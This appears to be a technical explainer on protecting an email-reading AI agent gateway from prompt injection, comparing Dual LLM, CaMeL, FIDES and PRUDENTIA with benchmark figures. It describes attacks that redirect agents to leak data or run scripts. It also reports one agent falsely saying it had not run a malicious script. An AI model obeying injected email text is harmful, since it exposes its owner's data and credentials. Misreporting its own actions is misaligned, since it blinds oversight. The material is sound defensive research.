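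A list of forbidden items fails whenever it omits a dangerous one, and this list omitted the parents of the folders it named. The maintainers had met the same problem with settings in April, when they replaced the list of protected settings with a short list of permitted ones. That remedy also works for folders, because an owner who permits one named folder doesn't have to think of every dangerous alternative. The advice reported with the flaws also includes removing the shell tool from any agent that answers messages on a channel, and turning on the sandbox for every session except the main one.

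### Recovering from a suspected compromise

An owner who suspects that an attacker's code has run on the gateway's machine has two separate problems. The attacker may have copied credentials, which would work from anywhere even after the owner wipes the disk. The attacker may also have left code on the machine, and changing passwords doesn't remove it.

Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) tells organisations to assume that an attacker has every credential the OpenClaw processes could reach, and to replace them all within 24 hours. For a gateway that ran in the owner's session, those credentials include the mailbox token, the model provider's access key, the Telegram and WhatsApp logins, the gateway's own token, the SSH keys and the logins for every website where the browser was signed in. They also include the logins for any account that someone could have reset through the mailbox.

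The owner should disconnect the machine first, then cancel and replace the credentials from a different device, because malicious code on the original machine could steal the new ones as soon as the owner typed them. A new password doesn't always cancel the tokens a service has already issued, so the owner also needs to remove the gateway from each account's list of connected programs and sign out all other sessions. They should also check the mailbox for forwarding rules and recovery addresses that they didn't set up.

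Rebuilding means erasing the machine and reinstalling the system from a trusted source. Deleting the malicious file is not enough, because code that ran with the owner's rights could have changed start-up files, scheduled jobs, skills or the agent's memory, and could have deleted the logs that would reveal this. Restoring a full backup of the gateway can bring those changes back. It is safer to restore only documents and set up the gateway, its skills and its settings from scratch.

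Isolation makes it easier to recover from a suspected attack. Suppose the morning-mail gateway runs in its own VM, with a read-only token for a second mailbox, one Telegram login and one model key. After a suspected attack, the owner cancels those three credentials and the gateway's own token, deletes the VM and starts a new one from a clean copy. If the gateway ran on an everyday laptop, the owner might spend a weekend replacing dozens of passwords and reinstalling everything. Thoughtworks advises owners to treat the host as disposable from the start and to assume that someone will compromise it.

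Recreating only OpenClaw's sandbox may not remove malicious files. According to the Podman documentation, files in a shared workspace remain when OpenClaw removes the container. With OpenShell in mirror mode, the next sandbox starts from the local workspace, including anything malicious that OpenClaw copied back earlier.

Owners also rarely know for certain that an attack succeeded. In the March demonstration, the agent ran the malicious script but reported that it had not. An owner with a disposable VM could have rebuilt it on suspicion alone.

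## Can an agent be built so that email text cannot choose its actions?

The February attack on the sandboxed reading agent did not breach the container, but a summary of a stranger's email still determined what the main agent did next. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with designs in which the program either chooses the actions from the user's request before any model reads untrusted text, or checks each action against the source of the information behind it. An email may still fool the model that reads it, but it can't make the agent call a tool the sender chose.

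Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six more limited designs.

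| Design | How it works | What an email can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The content and parameters of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | How the agent treats that one email |
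| Dual LLM | One model plans and a second, without tools, reads | The text the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | The values the program passes to its tools |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Not designed for email |

Map-reduce suits the morning-mail assistant's task of filing invoices. A separate model checks each attachment and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so at worst a malicious attachment is wrongly filed as one.

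### Two models, one of them without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's requests and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. A request to summarise the latest email goes through these steps:

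1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which returns a call to fetch the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model returns a call to summarise `$VAR1`.
4. The controller sends the email text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model returns an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

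The privileged model must never see the quarantined model's free text. Willison allows one exception, for answers that the controller can verify are in a fixed set of categories. OpenClaw's setup in February lacked this rule.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model, the protection is lost.

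### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes another gap in the two-model design and credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Malicious text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document there while still following its plan.

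Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model is given only the user's request and writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each value carries tags for its sources and for who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't themselves grant access to anything.

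Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function written in advance that allows or refuses the call based on what it does and the tags on its inputs. A policy might always allow fetching mail but allow sending only to trusted recipients. An address that the quarantined model extracted from an email is untrusted because the email is, so the interpreter would either refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

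*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting guarantee that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new branch. For the morning-mail assistant, the program would fetch new messages, have the quarantined model summarise them, save drafts and invoices, and send one Telegram message. Because the program contains no step that runs a shell command, an email cannot make it run one.

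This design also improves privacy, because the company that provides the privileged model never receives the contents of the mailbox. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read the email.

### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the agent chooses one step at a time and doesn't need a complete plan at the start. Labels determine which steps it may take.

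Each piece of data has an *integrity* label, trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Text that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. The model's context is also labeled, based on everything the model has read so far in the run.

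FIDES checks these labels against rules before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its parameters are trusted. Another lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Designers can adjust the rules for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

The confidentiality rule also prevents accidents. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see it, has asked about the figures. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco by itself.

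If the model read an untrusted email directly, its whole context would become untrusted and it would lose access to consequential tools for the rest of the run. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable, as in Willison's design. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it and lose access to those tools. It can also limit the quarantined model's answer to a single yes or no, which can influence a decision but can't contain an instruction.

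### Two requests to the same agent

Suppose the owner of a gateway built on FIDES asks it to "summarise my new mail". The planning model calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted messages in variables. The quarantined model summarises them, and FIDES puts the summary in another variable. The planning model then calls the Telegram tool, with the owner as recipient and that variable as the message. The rules permit all of these calls because the planning model chose them based only on the owner's request. A malicious email can make the summary false or empty, but it can't add a download to the calls.

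Now suppose the owner writes, "Do what Anna asks in her email." The planning model can fetch the message, but only the email says what to do next. If the model opens it, the model's context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks any consequential call or refers it to the owner. This is correct under the rules, but it means refusing to do what the owner asked.

This problem has two partial workarounds. The quarantined model could choose from a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. Anna could then choose among these harmless actions but couldn't add new ones. Or the owner could read the email and declare it trusted. The agent would then follow the email's instructions, including any command to run a program if the shell tool is available.

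No design can keep the sender from choosing the action here, because the owner has asked the agent to follow the sender's instructions. A design can only limit the choices or require the owner to review the action first. Trusting Anna doesn't solve this, for the same reasons a list of trusted senders isn't enough.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no rules enforced, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, which could still open its variables and act on what it read. With the rules enforced, no attack succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic check recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and judged that none was real.

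The rules also stopped many legitimate tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Ordinary, with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

FIDES therefore recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its average lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules doubled from 8 to 16 percentage points. Most of the GPT-4o failures the researchers inspected were intended. Many banking tasks, for instance, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same problem as "do what Anna asks".

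No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels, which were easy to assign in the test. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A gateway's developers don't have a list of future attacks, and they may overlook a source of untrusted text, as OpenClaw's developers did with shared contacts.

### Newer versions of these designs

The comparison with an unrestricted agent may exaggerate how much the rules hinder an agent, because many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how often an agent has to interrupt its user. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, adds to FIDES by giving the planning model the rules, so that the model can look for a plan that follows them.

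With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for any approvals. Adding labels and rules raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and PRUDENTIA reached 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole email, so a harmless email listing ten tasks needs one confirmation instead of ten. This is dangerous for a gateway because one careless endorsement gives every sentence in the email the user's authority, including any the user didn't notice. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that people stop harmful actions when asked, and they leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

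They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. The user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planning model never had to read what strangers had written.

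Connecting several protected agents can again let untrusted text choose their actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect three GPT-5.2 agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the data to an outsider. Nearly the same failure occurred in February's attack on OpenClaw.

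Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On their own benchmark, with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between the last two matters despite its size because an attacker can target the handover between agents, as the attack on the messaging agent shows. Multi-CaMeL makes the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

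### Defences built for OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao built a two-agent defence inside OpenClaw (*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, 2026). One agent reads the email and can only store a summary. The other can send email but sees only that summary. In the full version, the summary has fixed fields for the sender, subject, description and action items.

Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from a public Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 different attacks, 649 (2.83%) worked on an ordinary OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini. They then tested each version of the defence against those 649.

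| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent, with its summary in fixed fields | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents, with free-text summaries | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents, with fixed fields | 0 |

Separating the agents helped far more than formatting the summary. The reduction may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 649 attacks had already worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The test also covered sending email, not running code.

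Cheng and Tsao claim that the defence holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is", which goes beyond their evidence. Injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full version, and the acting agent read those summaries. The contest attacks weren't designed to survive a summary and mislead a second agent, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they tested no attacks adapted to their defence. veganmosfet's two-layer email did survive a summary and mislead a second agent in a similar arrangement, although one without the fixed fields. In the full two-model design, the acting agent wouldn't see the summary.

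Other defences for OpenClaw inspect actions as they happen. *ClawGuard* (2026) compares its defence with two older ones, Task Shield and MELON, which its developers rebuilt inside OpenClaw. They adapted the attacks that place instructions in web pages and local files from three existing benchmarks, so those attacks were not written with ClawGuard in mind. Wang and colleagues describe an added human-approval layer that blocked more attacks than OpenClaw did alone, but its rules matched known patterns and missed some encoded instructions and sandbox escapes.

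*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) comes closer to CaMeL and FIDES. It proposes recording the origin of incoming content and of each skill the agent writes, and checking that origin before the agent can schedule a job. OpenClaw's approvals examine the text of a command, which may look harmless, but not what prompted it. In May the proposal was still a sketch, and OpenClaw had not adopted it. The planned experiment includes attacks that adapt to the defence, at least 200 runs per condition, and 50 harmless turns between the injection and the measurement.

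### Lost flexibility and the work of writing rules

An agent that must plan before reading can't respond freely to what it finds. This limits it most when it operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover many possible states. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for such work averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

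An email assistant may lose much less usefulness. Costa and colleagues judged that the sequence of actions doesn't depend on untrusted content in 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks, although half of those tasks need a quarantined model to read something. The share was a little under 60% for banking and Slack tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness in most cases. But a general assistant would lose more on jobs it can't plan in advance, such as investigating a fault and fixing whatever it finds.

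According to the CaMeL paper, users must also specify and maintain security policies, which Willison says makes him "deeply nervous" even after two decades in application security. For each new tool, Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway needs a description of the tool's output, a function that assigns labels and a policy. That is a lot of work for a personal gateway with dozens of add-ons written by different people.

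Developers can automate part of it. Microsoft suggests inferring labels from descriptions that many tools already have, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts the outside world. Nikolaou and colleagues let people state requirements in ordinary language, which a model translates into formal logic. One of their rules is

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

which means that on every path through the plan, any direct message goes to a trusted recipient. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's plan against such rules before any tool runs, and returns a failed plan to the model with an example of what would go wrong. It can also require a later step, for instance that the agent close every ticket it opens, which CaMeL's checks on single tool calls can't naturally express. It simplifies loops and may therefore reject some safe plans. An automatic check can reject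 a badly formed rule, but a well-formed rule may still not be what the user meant.

### Harm within a correct plan

Fixing the sequence of actions in advance gives little protection if one of the actions is dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injected instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. If the plan included "run the attached script", the sender could run code without changing the plan. CaMeL and FIDES can restrict parameters as well as actions, but only if somebody has written a suitable rule. Leaving the shell out of the plan is simpler and doesn't require such a rule.

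Even a permitted email to the intended recipient can do harm. If the assistant drafts a reply to an attacker, hidden text in the attacker's message could make the assistant include private information in characters the owner can't see. A confidentiality rule would stop this if the information had the right label. FIDES does not track everything an observer might infer from which tools the agent calls.

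False text is harder to deal with. All three designs allow the quarantined model to write a summary that falsely says an invoice is due today or urges the owner to install a program. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter rule could require a message's content to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of a stranger's email. A gateway could show the sender's name beside each item and label the summary as untrusted, which would help the owner judge whether to believe it.

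FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. They are not meant to stop a malicious skill from ClawHub or someone who has stolen the gateway's token.

### Which products use these designs

Microsoft has gone furthest towards a usable product. In May 2026, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. One of the sample programs defends an email agent. By default, the framework keeps untrusted content from the main model, but it treats the output of any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets one label leaves a gap. Microsoft has asked users whether to reverse this default.

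GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, has experimental support that users must switch on and that covers only some tools. GitHub's connector for agents can label what it returns, for instance by marking issues from public repositories as untrusted.

Personal gateways have adopted much less. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), NVIDIA's NemoClaw neither separates instructions from data nor tracks how information flows between tools. IronClaw partly protects instructions and restricts some unsafe flows. SafeClaw-R, another defence for OpenClaw, doesn't track data flow between tools either.

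The owner of a morning-mail assistant can get much of the benefit without any of these products, because the job follows the same steps every day. An ordinary script can fetch the mail, give it to a model that has no tools, and send the result to one Telegram chat. The script serves as the fixed plan, and the model's output never reaches an agent that can act on it. This works for the summary and the reply texts, but not for a general assistant whose owner makes a different request each time.
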